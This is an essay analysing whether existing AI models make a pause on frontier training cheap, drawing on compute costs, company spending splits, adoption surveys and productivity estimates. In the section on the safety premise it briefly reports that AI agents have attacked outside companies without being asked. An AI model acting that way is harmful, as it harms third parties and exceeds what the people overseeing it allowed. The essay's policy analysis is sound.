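# Whether existing AI models make a pause on frontier training affordable

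## What a pause on frontier training stops and what it leaves running

A pause on frontier training is a proposed halt on training AI models more capable than any that exist today. A single company could adopt one, a government could impose one on the companies in its territory, or many governments could agree on one together. Under any of these, people would keep using existing models. Supporters mostly want time for researchers to learn how to control more capable systems and for governments to prepare for them. Opponents point, among other things, to the benefits the world would give up. Some people answer that it would give up little, because it has hardly begun to use the models it already has. Whether they are right depends partly on what work AI companies do, since a pause would stop only some of it.

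### One model from training to replacement

OpenAI released the model GPT-4o in 2024 and sold it through its chatbot ChatGPT. Like other models of its kind, it began as a very large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, developers feed such a network huge quantities of text, images and audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts the data badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

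Engineers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what goes into AI development, puts GPT-4o somewhere between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, is the better guide to cost. Epoch AI estimates that its final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The run would have cost about $130 million at the low end of all three ranges and about $1.2 billion at the high end.

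Pause proposals target frontier training. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's account of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, describes what the participants thought a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban models above some threshold, such as GPT-4's training compute, and would either leave smaller models and new uses alone or hand them to a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. GPT-4 was at the frontier then, so the same proposal today would have to set its threshold near the largest existing models.

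Post-training covers everything developers do to a model's weights after pretraining. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they reward outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, as a correct proof or working program would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates post-training as moderately compute-intensive and very labour-intensive. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built o1 and o3, "reasoning" models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, on top of GPT-4o and its smaller version, and that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the original model's compute.

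Whether a pause would stop post-training depends on its wording. A pause would normally permit fine-tuning an old model to read X-rays, because the result doesn't go beyond the general frontier. A long reinforcement learning run that makes an old model more capable than today's best one is frontier training by any sensible definition, but a limit on compute could easily miss it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, makes this criticism of existing rules. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, had one of 10²⁶. Both are based on the assumption that capability comes mainly from bigger pretraining runs. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a counterexample. Epoch AI estimates that the model's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so a cap at GPT-4.5's level would have allowed it.

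Developers can turn a finished model into a product, or let others build on it, without another frontier training run. OpenAI's ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Customers can also reach a model through a programming interface and build their own services on it. Some developers publish the weights of their models, so that anyone can download, run and modify these "open-weight" models.

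Once a model is trained, compute goes into inference, which means running the model to answer a question or carry out a task. Each answer costs very little, but serving a billion people for a year costs a great deal, and reasoning models cost more per answer because they generate more text. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on inference across all its products from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was its flagship, against $6 billion of revenue. That inference spending is more than three times the highest figure above for GPT-4.5's final training run. A pause on frontier training would still allow inference and routine upkeep, in which developers fine-tune a model on new material or connect it to a database of recent facts without repeating pretraining.

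The last stage is replacement. GPT-5 became OpenAI's flagship and held that position for about five months, though OpenAI kept selling GPT-4o alongside it. Customers would notice a pause at this stage. The expected successor would not arrive, though the models they already use would keep working and might improve somewhat.

### Who pauses, and what they pause

The smallest pause covers one company and needs no law or consent from anyone else. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It continued to sell its Claude models. Astral Codex Ten describes a more deliberate version, in which the leading developer waits until dangerous AI is close and then pauses for slightly less time than its nearest rival needs to catch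 up.

A national pause binds every company under one government's jurisdiction, including unwilling ones. An international agreement extends the ban to the companies of every country that signs, and its members might withhold advanced chips from countries that refuse. A pause can also cover a group of companies without covering a whole country. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes several ways to arrange this: developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a joint commitment, or submit to a shared auditor who tells all of them when one company's model fails a safety test. It also considers a law requiring developers to test and to pause. Competitors who agree not to develop a product may break antitrust law, which the paper lists among the main obstacles.

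The scope of a pause determines who has to stop, but not what they have to stop doing, and people use the word "pause" for quite different things. A halt on release lets a company train a new model and use it internally, but forbids the company to sell it. A ban on use goes much further, taking away models that people already rely on. For open-weight models, such a ban may be close to unenforceable, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A pause on frontier training prohibits neither release nor use.

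Real proposals often combine a training pause with restrictions on use. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops training it, explicitly including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer also keeps the model off the market, restricts access to similar models already on sale, and withholds related research. Restricting access to models already on sale is a partial ban on use, and its costs are very different from those of a training pause. Most conclusions based on existing models being good substitutes hold only if those models stay available.

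### How companies divide their compute

The same chips can often train a model or serve one, so a pause on training would free computing capacity. How much it would free depends on how a company splits its compute between research, training and serving customers, which companies rarely publish. Epoch AI reconstructed OpenAI's 2024 split from press reports about documents the company had shown to investors, and gave a rougher figure for 2025 in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The spending total for 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic now has a better source, the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before offering shares to the public, from which Tom's Hardware worked out a split in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

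| Company and period | Compute spending | Research and training | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | about 74% | about 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | roughly half | roughly half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | at least 51% | at most 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at least 66% | at most 34% |

The rows measure slightly different things. OpenAI's figures for 2024 include projections for the last quarter and probably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, which would make the true share for serving higher. Anthropic's "research and training" includes its own employees' use of Claude, which is inference that a pause would not stop. The 34% for serving users is made up of 27% for paying customers and up to 7% for free access. Despite these differences in measurement, OpenAI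 shifted towards serving, while the share of compute Anthropic spent on customers fell even as its revenue grew fourteenfold in a year.

Final training runs account for only part of the research and training column. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, and the range above for GPT-4.5's final run, $130 million to $1.2 billion, is small beside a $5 billion total. A pause would free the compute for final runs, and experiments meant only to prepare for those runs would lose their purpose, but the pause might not free everything else in the column. A company might well keep looking for better training methods, whether to improve its existing models or to be ready when the pause ends, and a rule against large runs would not stop it.

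The table therefore gives an upper limit on the serving capacity a pause could free. If Anthropic had used every chip to serve users in the first half of 2026, it could have served roughly three times as much; OpenAI could have served twice as much in 2025. Customers would probably have used the extra capacity, at least at Anthropic. The company describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says that customers want more of it than it has, according to Tom's Hardware. Spending is also growing quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to figures in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the split from the first half still held, more than $6 billion of that went to something other than serving users.

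Even a worldwide pause on frontier training would leave most of the world's AI chips doing the same work as before. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of global AI compute at the end of 2025. A good part of Google's and Meta's chips are used for recommender systems or, in Google's case, rented to cloud customers.

### What a substitute does to the cost of a ban

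Suppose a city closes a bridge. A commuter values the crossing at $10 a day, after tolls and petrol, but there is also a tunnel, slightly slower, which is worth $9 a day to her. The closure costs her $1 a day. If there were no tunnel it would cost her the full $10. In general:

cost of a ban = value of the forbidden thing − value of the best permitted alternative

The cost of a ban is the value of what it forbids minus the value of the best permitted alternative, though people who argue about bans often quote only the first figure. Under a ban on using AI models, the alternative is doing the work without one, whereas a pause on frontier training still lets people use the best model that already exists. If next year's models would be worth $500 billion a year to their users and this year's would be worth $400 billion for the same jobs (invented figures), the training pause costs $100 billion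 a year. That loss may be spread unevenly, because the existing model is nearly as good for some jobs and no use at all for others.

The values with and without a pause both have to be what people would actually get in the year in question. Say existing models yield $100 billion a year now and could yield $400 billion if everyone used them fully. The unused $300 billion can't be set against the loss from a pause, because people would go on adopting existing models without a pause too. Suppose that three years from now the world would get $300 billion a year with a pause and $350 billion without one. The pause would then cost $50 billion that year, and the $200 billion of growth wouldn't affect the comparison because it happens either way. A large amount of unused value means that life could keep improving during a pause, but showing that the pause costs little requires evidence that newer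 models would have added little more.

The loss from a pause is close to zero on the first day, since the forbidden models would not have existed yet anyway. It grows as the missing generations add up. With GPT-5's five months as a guide, a one-year pause could mean skipping two or three flagships from a single company.

A pause on frontier training would leave companies free to use the models they have already trained, including some that are not on sale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist. In the autumn of 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* mentioned two more models, Wonder and Argon, that were still being evaluated. Unlike a halt on release, a pause on training alone would let developers finish testing models like these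 and sell them.

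## The argument, premise by premise

The idea that society would lose little from a pause because people underuse existing models is about as old as the public campaign for a pause. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The institute is a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, and more than 30,000 people signed its letter. Most of the letter is about danger, but the last paragraph describes an "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the systems that already existed and society would have time to adapt. The letter doesn't estimate what society would lose by waiting.

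Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for years that advanced AI could kill everyone, wanted an indefinite halt but used much the same image. On Lex Fridman's podcast he said that "we have planted our seeds and now we wait and reap the rewards", with no larger training runs.

Nardo (2023) turned the image into an economic argument in *AI Summer Harvest*, published on LessWrong, a forum whose members often discuss AI risk. Nardo argued that a lab gains nothing by scaling up its models faster than the economy can turn them into products, just as a farmer gains nothing by sowing seeds faster than he can bring in the crop. On this view, slowing down has no significant economic cost. Nardo wanted campaigners to lead with the harvest argument when they talked to policymakers.

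In a longer post of April 2023, *Excessive AI growth-rate yields little socio-economic benefit*, Nardo explained why the benefits of AI arrive slowly. Prices are sticky, employees have contracts, and companies with outdated methods can survive for years. Nardo guessed that the economy would need five to ten years to absorb GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. This was a "rough intuition", based on such things as how long people stay in a job and how often politicians face re-election. On that estimate, OpenAI could have released GPT-4 between 2028 and 2033 with the same benefits to society. Nardo recommended a speed limit under which the largest permitted training run would grow by 58% a year, and GPT-4 would have become legal in 2029.

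*No Summer Harvest*, a reply posted on the same forum within days, is mostly an argument that a pause wouldn't last. Its author assumed that the next leading model would cost $1 billion to train and would add $500 billion a year to the American economy. A company that captured 1% of that gain would make about $4 billion in the first year after training costs, so somebody would train the model unless governments stopped everyone. The author doubted that governments would.

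If the $500 billion figure were right, it would also be a serious objection to the claim that a pause is cheap. I don't think the figure is sound, because the author assumed, without giving evidence, that the next model would make American services 3% more productive.

The author's second estimate, about $1 trillion, starts from a study by Eloundou and colleagues of how much work language models could speed up. That study covered models that already existed, so the estimate is a guess at undeployed value, which is already part of the harvest argument. It is little help in estimating what the next model would add. A reader also objected that the profit calculation ignored the cost of inference, and the author later agreed that the calculation was probably wrong.

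The argument came back in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and the heads of OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea. Rodriguez (2026) said in a podcast episode for the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that "we're nowhere near making the most of the AI that we already have", but gave no figures.

Business commentators who were less interested in safety reached a similar view. An October 2026 article in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, welcomed a slowdown as a chance for companies to catch up with tools they already have. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, used the tagline "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" to pitch slower frontier development to people who want faster progress.

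### The five premises

Nobody quoted above sets the argument out in full. Assembled from their various versions, it goes like this:

1. Existing models hold large undeployed value.
2. Slow adoption, and not a lack of capability, limits what AI yields now.
3. Existing models are safe enough to deploy widely.
4. Adoption would continue during a pause.
5. So the world would lose little by pausing frontier training.

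The first premise is the easiest to accept, at least in a modest form, which requires only that people could get a lot more out of today's models than they do. Writing for the Future of Life Institute a year after the open letter, Aguirre (2024) went further in *The Pause Letter*, arguing that there is no reason to believe the benefits people hope for in healthcare and science require vastly more powerful systems. If he is right, a pause could last a very long time without giving up much of those benefits. But he also wanted investment in new, narrower systems for specific problems, so he wasn't relying on existing models alone.

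The second premise combines two claims, and one can be true without the other. Hardly anyone disputes that adoption is slow in most companies, but it is harder to tell whether capability is holding it back. According to The National, adoption is slow because companies have to connect models to their own data, redesign how work gets done and teach employees to delegate. A columnist in Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* complains that his bank still has no chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer, while unreleased models solve research problems in mathematics. He expects some banks to get much better chatbots soon, because Anthropic has launched a joint venture that places its engineers inside other companies. If the bank lacks only a few engineers, the problem is adoption. But it would look equally slow from outside if it had tried the best available model and found that it still makes too many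 mistakes with people's money, in which case the problem would be capability.

The National's own evidence has this ambiguity. The article cites a randomised study by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, in which experienced programmers working on familiar code took 19% longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The article attributes the slowdown to organisational bottlenecks, but a simpler explanation is that the tools weren't good enough for that work.

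The safety premise is awkward for people who want a pause because they fear advanced AI. They have to believe that existing models are safe enough to spread through the economy and that the next ones are too dangerous to train. That position is coherent, but it requires the threshold for danger to fall conveniently between the two. The signatories of the 2023 letter didn't fully hold this position, since they wanted labs to spend the pause making existing systems safer and more reliable. Rodriguez says that today's models could transform medicine, but in the same episode she says that outside testers couldn't tell whether OpenAI's new model Astra was safe and that OpenAI released it anyway.

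The most powerful model a pause would allow also depends on when the pause starts. The March 2023 open letter called for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. A pause today would leave in use models that the letter's signatories wanted nobody to train yet, and AI agents have already attacked outside companies without being asked to. Supporters could set the limit at an earlier model, but that would mean a partial ban on use, which would have much greater downsides.

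If some existing models turn out to be unsafe for wide use, people will get less from them with or without a pause, so this doesn't automatically mean they would lose more by pausing. They would lose more if next year's models would have been safer and more reliable, and less if those models would have been worse.

The evidence for the fourth premise is mostly expert opinion. In CNA's *‘Trading chaos for reliability’*, a report from September 2026, Jonathan Lee of the AI governance group Concordia AI predicts that consumers would barely feel a slowdown, because they and companies would still be adopting earlier advances. He was talking about longer testing and slower releases, and his prediction is harder to defend for a complete stop. A pause might even help adoption, since companies would no longer have a reason to put off building around today's models while they wait for a much better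 one in five months. But some of the money behind adoption comes from investors who are counting on better models.

### A worked example

Even if the first four premises are true, the conclusion needs one more step, because the loss from a pause is the difference between what would happen with a pause and what would happen without one.

An example shows how that difference grows. All its numbers are invented. Existing models could yield 100 a year if everyone used them fully, and they yield 20 now. Adoption closes the gap between actual and potential output at a rate of a fifth a year. Under a pause the potential stays at 100, and without one it grows at 30% a year. Both rates compound continuously. If Y is yearly output, P is the potential and t is the number of years since the pause began, then Y grows at this rate:

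dY/dt = 0.2 × (P − Y)

Under a pause P is 100, and without one P is 100e^(0.3t). The solutions are:

with a pause: Y = 100 − 80e^(−0.2t)

without a pause: Y = 40e^(0.3t) − 20e^(−0.2t)

| Length of pause | Yearly output at the end, with a pause | Yearly output at the same date, without a pause | Total lost during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 27.6 | 28.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 year | 34.5 | 37.6 | 1 |
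| 2 years | 46 | 59 | 8.5 |
| 5 years | 71 | 172 | 154 |

On these numbers, the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have cost almost nothing. A one-year pause loses less than 4% of what AI would have yielded that year, and a five-year pause loses nearly 40% of the five-year total. For short pauses, the total loss grows roughly with the cube of the length, so doubling the length multiplies the loss by about eight. This is because the missing improvement in the frontier grows in proportion to time, and adoption turns only part of that improvement into output each year. The shortfall in yearly output therefore grows with the square of time, and the sum of those shortfalls grows with the cube.

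The 80 of undeployed value does not affect the losses in the last column. If existing models already yielded 90 of their possible 100, both paths would start 70 higher, that head start would fade at the same rate on both, and the losses would not change. So in this example, proving the first premise alone would establish nothing about the loss from a pause. Slow adoption does help the argument. If adoption closed a tenth of the gap each year instead of a fifth, the loss from a short pause would be about half as large.

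The farmer analogy fits a different model of adoption, since he can harvest only a fixed amount each year, however much he has sown. Suppose adoption adds 16 to yearly output every year, whatever happens at the frontier. This is the starting rate in the first version (a fifth of 80). Output then rises from 20 to 36 after one year, 52 after two and 100 after five, with or without a pause, so the world loses no output from a pause during those five years. After that, output under a pause stays at 100 because existing AI models have been fully adopted, while without a pause it keeps rising by 16 a year.

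Under the farmer's assumption, undeployed value matters a great deal because it determines how long a pause can last before any value is lost. If existing models had started at 90, that period would have been about seven and a half months instead of five years. So the first premise supports the argument only together with a strong form of the second, in which the speed of adoption doesn't depend on how good the best models are.

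The table leaves out losses after the pause ends, which can be larger than the losses during it. The one-year pause causes a loss of 1 while it lasts. If the frontier then resumes growing at 30% a year from where it stopped, about another 6.5 is lost in the following year, because the frontier is still a year behind. If developers could instead jump straight to the models they would otherwise have had, the loss in that year would be about 2.8. This could happen if chips and methods accumulate during the pause (a compute overhang), although many people who worry about safety would consider it the worst way for a pause to end. The example also leaves out any harm that a pause prevents, which is the reason most supporters want one.

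### Do better models speed adoption?

In both versions of the example, existing models hold the same amount of value and people are adopting them at the same rate today. The versions differ in whether a better model makes the yield grow faster, either because more people adopt it or because each user gets more out of it.

Readers of Nardo's longer post criticized it on this point. One argued that GPT-4's effects would be bigger than GPT-3.5's would have been and would take no longer to spread through the economy. Another compared companies to developing countries that skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones. A company adopting language models in 2024 would start with the best one available, rather than installing GPT-2, then GPT-3, then GPT-4. If these readers are right, the comparison with the farmer is misleading, because a company can get more from a better model with the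 same effort.

Nardo replied that spreading the labour-market upheaval over five to ten years is better than fitting it into three months. That may well be true, but it's a different argument, about the harm that sudden change does to workers. Someone could accept it and still think that a pause gives up a lot of output.

The farmer's assumption seems more plausible for the kind of work The National describes. Factories took time to benefit from electricity because their owners had to redesign them around electric motors, and they presumably would still have had to do so if the motors had been more powerful. Similarly, a manager who hasn't decided which jobs to give to AI won't decide sooner because a model has improved at mathematics. The assumption is less clearly right for agents, which can open applications and complete a task in several steps with little supervision. A more capable agent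 might do some of the integration work that companies now find slow.

Most business customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with", Maya Mikhailov, who runs the company Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*. This suggests that most companies wouldn't notice if the next model failed to arrive. But the same article cites an index from the company Ramp in which the top 1% of businesses account for the vast majority of AI companies' revenue from business customers. If those heavy users also get most of the value, and if they use the newest models, then counting companies is misleading. The heavy users could start to lose out within months, even if most companies didn't notice a pause for years. An estimate of the total loss would have to weight each group by the value it gets, and revenue is only a rough proxy for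 that.

If a lab gained nothing by moving faster than the economy can absorb its products, it would slow down without any rule. Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship whom PYMNTS also consulted, expects this to happen. So far it hasn't at Anthropic, where research and training still take most of the compute. But that doesn't settle the question, because labs also have reasons to race that have nothing to do with today's customers. The Mint columnist lists several: each lab hopes to be first to a model that improves itself, their leaders don't trust one another with that much power, and they fear that China will catch up.

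Anthropic's rapid sales growth is better evidence against the farmer analogy, because it came from models far more capable than GPT-4. That growth would be hard to explain if the economy needed five to ten years to absorb GPT-3.5 before it could use GPT-4. Some customers may be paying for experiments that come to nothing, and a few heavy users could account for much of the growth, so the sales don't prove that the whole economy adopts AI faster when models improve. But they make it unlikely that more capable models have no effect on how much value people get from AI.

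*No Summer Harvest* ends by raising a further complication for a long pause. The more widely people use existing models, the more the next one is worth. A company that has already connected its data to a model and reorganised its work around it can often switch to a better one cheaply. If adoption goes well during a pause, the economy therefore becomes better prepared to use the models that the pause forbids, and companies and governments have more to gain by ending it.

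## How much value existing models have yet to deliver

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly uses AI. In another survey from the same months, American workers reported using generative AI for about 6% of their working hours. Both figures are probably about right, because the first measures how many organisations use AI at all and the second measures how much workers use it. The value that existing models have yet to deliver depends mostly on the second, because a company counts as a user once a single department has taken up a chatbot.

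### How widely and how deeply people use AI

The Census Bureau asks the broadest sample of American companies about their AI use. According to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), the survey covers 1.2 million businesses, which take turns answering, and about 20,000 reply in each two-week round. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then widened the question to any business function, so older figures aren't comparable. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months.

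Those percentages give a plumber with two employees the same weight as a large bank, and 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses a special AI supplement to the same survey and weights each firm by its number of workers, which raises the share using AI from 18% to 32%. Even among firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. A separate Atlanta Fed survey of executives, which Allen also reports, found that 78% of the labour force works at a firm that uses AI in some way. Allen treats that as an upper bound on the share of workers with access to AI tools.

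*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, many of them senior executives, about their own organisations. At companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling AI agents, which means it had gone beyond experiments and pilots in at least one function. That was up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. Only 37% said that AI had added anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as in 2025. Yet 80% of those who use AI in their jobs said it made them more productive.

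The 40% figure makes agents look more common than they are. The Stanford AI Index for 2026 puts the use of agents in single digits in almost every business function, according to The National. McKinsey's newer numbers are only slightly higher, with at most 12% of respondents scaling agents in any one function. A big company has many functions and needs agents in only one to be counted in the 40%. The index also reports that 88% of organisations use AI, the same as McKinsey's figure for 2025. It may well come from McKinsey, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence.

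The best measure of depth comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of a representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the results. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2% of employed adults in the second quarter of 2026 had used generative AI for work in the past week. The share of all working hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3%, and the share saved by it rose from 1.6% to 2.2%. The figure for time saved is based on a question in Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, which asked people who had used AI at work that week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. People may estimate this badly, but the question is at least about a benefit.

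If every employed adult saved as much time as those 39% do, the total saving would rise from 2.2% to about 5.6% of working hours. This is a generous estimate of what wider use could add without heavier use per person, because many people who don't use AI have jobs it can help with less, such as driving trucks or looking after animals.

Spending is even more uneven than use. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, tracks what more than 70,000 American businesses pay for AI. In Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), the top 1% of firms spent about $7,450 per employee per month, the top 10% spent $611, and the median firm spent $11.38. The Atlanta Fed (2026) expects American firms to spend roughly $2,000 per employee on AI this year. That is about 15 times the annual spending of Ramp's median firm, as one would expect if a few firms account for most of the money.

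Some of this gap, though, comes from how AI spending is recorded, not from undeployed value. Ramp counts payments for cloud chips and direct access to models, as TechInformed notes, so the top 1% probably includes software companies that build AI into products for other firms. A dentist whose booking software runs on a language model is using AI, but the spending appears in the software company's accounts.

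### What full use of existing models would be worth

Surveys show how people use AI now. Estimating the value that models have yet to deliver also requires knowing what people could gain from the same models if everyone used them fully. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) attempts to estimate this for the United States, holding model capability fixed.

The researchers took 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. For each one, Claude itself estimated how long a competent professional would have needed to do the task without AI and how long the user had spent doing it with Claude. By these estimates, the average task would have taken the professional about 1.4 hours, and Claude cut the time by about 80%.

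They then matched these conversations to a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Claude estimated how workers divide their time between those tasks, and official wage data gave each occupation's share of all American wages. The gain in national labour productivity is then a sum over all tasks:

gain = Σ (occupation's share of wages × task's share of working time × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI))

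This applies Hulten's theorem, under which a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total output in proportion to that part's size. The economist Daron Acemoglu used the same approach in 2024. Tasks missing from the sample count as zero.

Claude estimates that programmers, for example, spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. An 80% time saving is a fivefold speed-up, and ln 5 is about 1.61, so this task contributes 0.23 × 1.61 = 0.37 to the measure of programmers' productivity. If programmers earned 1% of all wages (an invented figure), faster coding would add 0.37% to national productivity.

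Adding up every task and spreading the total over ten years gives 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, which would double the average rate since 2019. After ten years, American workers would produce nearly 20% more per hour than they otherwise would. The ten-year period for universal adoption is an assumption, so the calculation estimates the size of the potential gain but is not evidence of how quickly it will come.

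The 80% saving is probably the weakest step. Claude has no record of what happens after a conversation ends, including any time the user spends checking and correcting the answer. Anthropic tested Claude's estimates of how long work takes against records of 1,000 real software tasks, and they were nearly as good as the developers' own estimates (a rank correlation with the true times of 0.44, against 0.50). But the test didn't measure how much of that time AI saves. Randomised trials have mostly found smaller savings, which Anthropic lists as 56%, 40%, 26%, 14% and in some cases less than zero, though some of these trials tested older models.

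The formula may also overstate the total saving, because people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, and the formula applies the saving from those tasks to every instance of the same task across the economy.

Anthropic revised the estimate in January 2026 to address two further criticisms, one of which is that models sometimes fail. By its own assessment, Claude succeeded at about 70% of tasks on Claude.ai that need less than a high-school education and about 66% of college-level ones. Multiplying each time saving by the task's success rate reduces the estimate from 1.8 points to 1.2. For businesses that connect to Claude through its programming interface, the figure falls to 1.0.

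The other criticism is about bottlenecks. The logarithm in the formula implies that a programmer who can write code five times faster still spends 23% of the week coding, and that the extra code partly makes up for the tasks that haven't sped up, so total output rises by about 45%. If instead every piece of code needs a fixed amount of testing, meetings and documentation, the speed-up frees only 18% of the working week, and total output rises by about 23%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. It is 1 in the original estimate and 0 when each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. With σ at 0.5, Anthropic's estimate falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 points a year.

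A footnote to the revision shows that the estimate also depends heavily on which tasks are counted. Because the new sample had a million conversations, it included many rare tasks, and the researchers had to decide how common a task must be to count. They chose a cutoff that reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year. Without a cutoff, the result would have been about 5 points a year.

Changing one number in the original formula gives a more sceptical estimate. In the St. Louis figures, workers use AI for 6.3% of working hours and save time equal to another 2.2%, so work that would have taken 8.5 hours takes 6.3, a saving of 26%. This matches one of the trials on Anthropic's list and is far below 80%. Using 26% in the formula reduces the extra growth to about 0.3 percentage points a year.

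| Change to Anthropic's calculation | Extra growth per year, in percentage points | Productivity gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | about 20% |
| Discount for failed tasks | 1.0 to 1.2 | 10% to 13% |
| Bottlenecks (σ = 0.5) | 0.7 to 0.9 | 7% to 9% |
| Failed tasks and bottlenecks together | 0.6 to 0.8 | 6% to 8% |
| Tasks that substitute easily (σ = 1.5) | 2.2 to 2.6 | 24% to 29% |
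| Count rare tasks too | about 5 | more than 60% |
| Time saving of 26% instead of 80% | about 0.3 | about 3% |

Workers already save about 2% of their hours. If the last row is right, existing models have delivered more than half of their value, and the first premise of the harvest argument looks weak. If the first row is right, about nine-tenths of the value is still to come.

Those two rows differ mainly in how much time each use of AI saves, rather than in how many people use it. Anthropic's original result is roughly what you would get if AI sped up 11% of all paid work fivefold, and by the St. Louis figures, AI already helps with about 8% of paid work. So most of the undeployed value in the headline estimate comes from assuming that each use saves far more time than workers report. If that is right, companies will have to get much more out of each use, not just add users, before they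 see most of the gain.

All of these estimates could be too low for the models that exist today. Anthropic's conversations date from 2025, before it released its model Claude Opus 4.5, and a pause starting now would leave much better models in use. The formula also covers only faster completion of existing tasks, not scientific discoveries or the gains companies might make by reorganising. On the evidence so far, existing models almost certainly have some value left to deliver, but it could be a few per cent of output or several times that.

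### Are companies slow, or are the models not good enough?

Supporters of the second premise usually compare AI to electricity. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from one big engine, through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with one big electric motor and left the rest alone gained fairly little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners arrange the floor to suit the work. Similarly, companies bought computers long before they reorganised their processes around digital information.

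Economists call one version of this pattern the productivity J-curve. A company pays for redesigning its work and training its staff before it gets the extra output, so its measured productivity can fall before it rises. McKinsey's findings fit this well, since more companies are scaling AI but the share reporting an effect on earnings hasn't changed. The economy chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index (2026) describes a similar gap between measurable gains in narrow tasks and early, mixed evidence for whole economies. But the same results would appear if the models weren't good enough to be worth reorganising around.

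Better evidence for the lag comes from comparing people who do the same work. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) draws on nearly 14,000 workers, each of whom saw the ten most important tasks in their occupation and marked which they did and which they regularly did with AI. More than 40% of tasks had adoption rates above 20%, but fewer than 3% had rates above 50%. So for most tasks, some workers use AI and most don't, although they could all buy the same models. Age, education and sex explain little of the difference. Experience with AI seems to matter more, since workers who have used it for at least six months use it for more of their tasks.

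Anthropic (2026) similarly found in its own data that experienced Claude users attempt higher-value tasks and are more likely to get a successful answer. If people learn to get more out of a fixed model, the value it delivers will keep rising during a pause. Some of the effect is probably selection, because people for whom Claude works badly tend to give up before becoming experienced users. Workers who don't use AI for a task may also have tried it and found that it failed on their version of the task.

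Companies vary in the same way. The Mint columnist who complained about his bank's chatbot also mentions early adopters whose bots negotiate contracts and check invoices against deliveries. Existing models can evidently do this work at some companies, so the models are less likely to be the reason similar firms haven't started.

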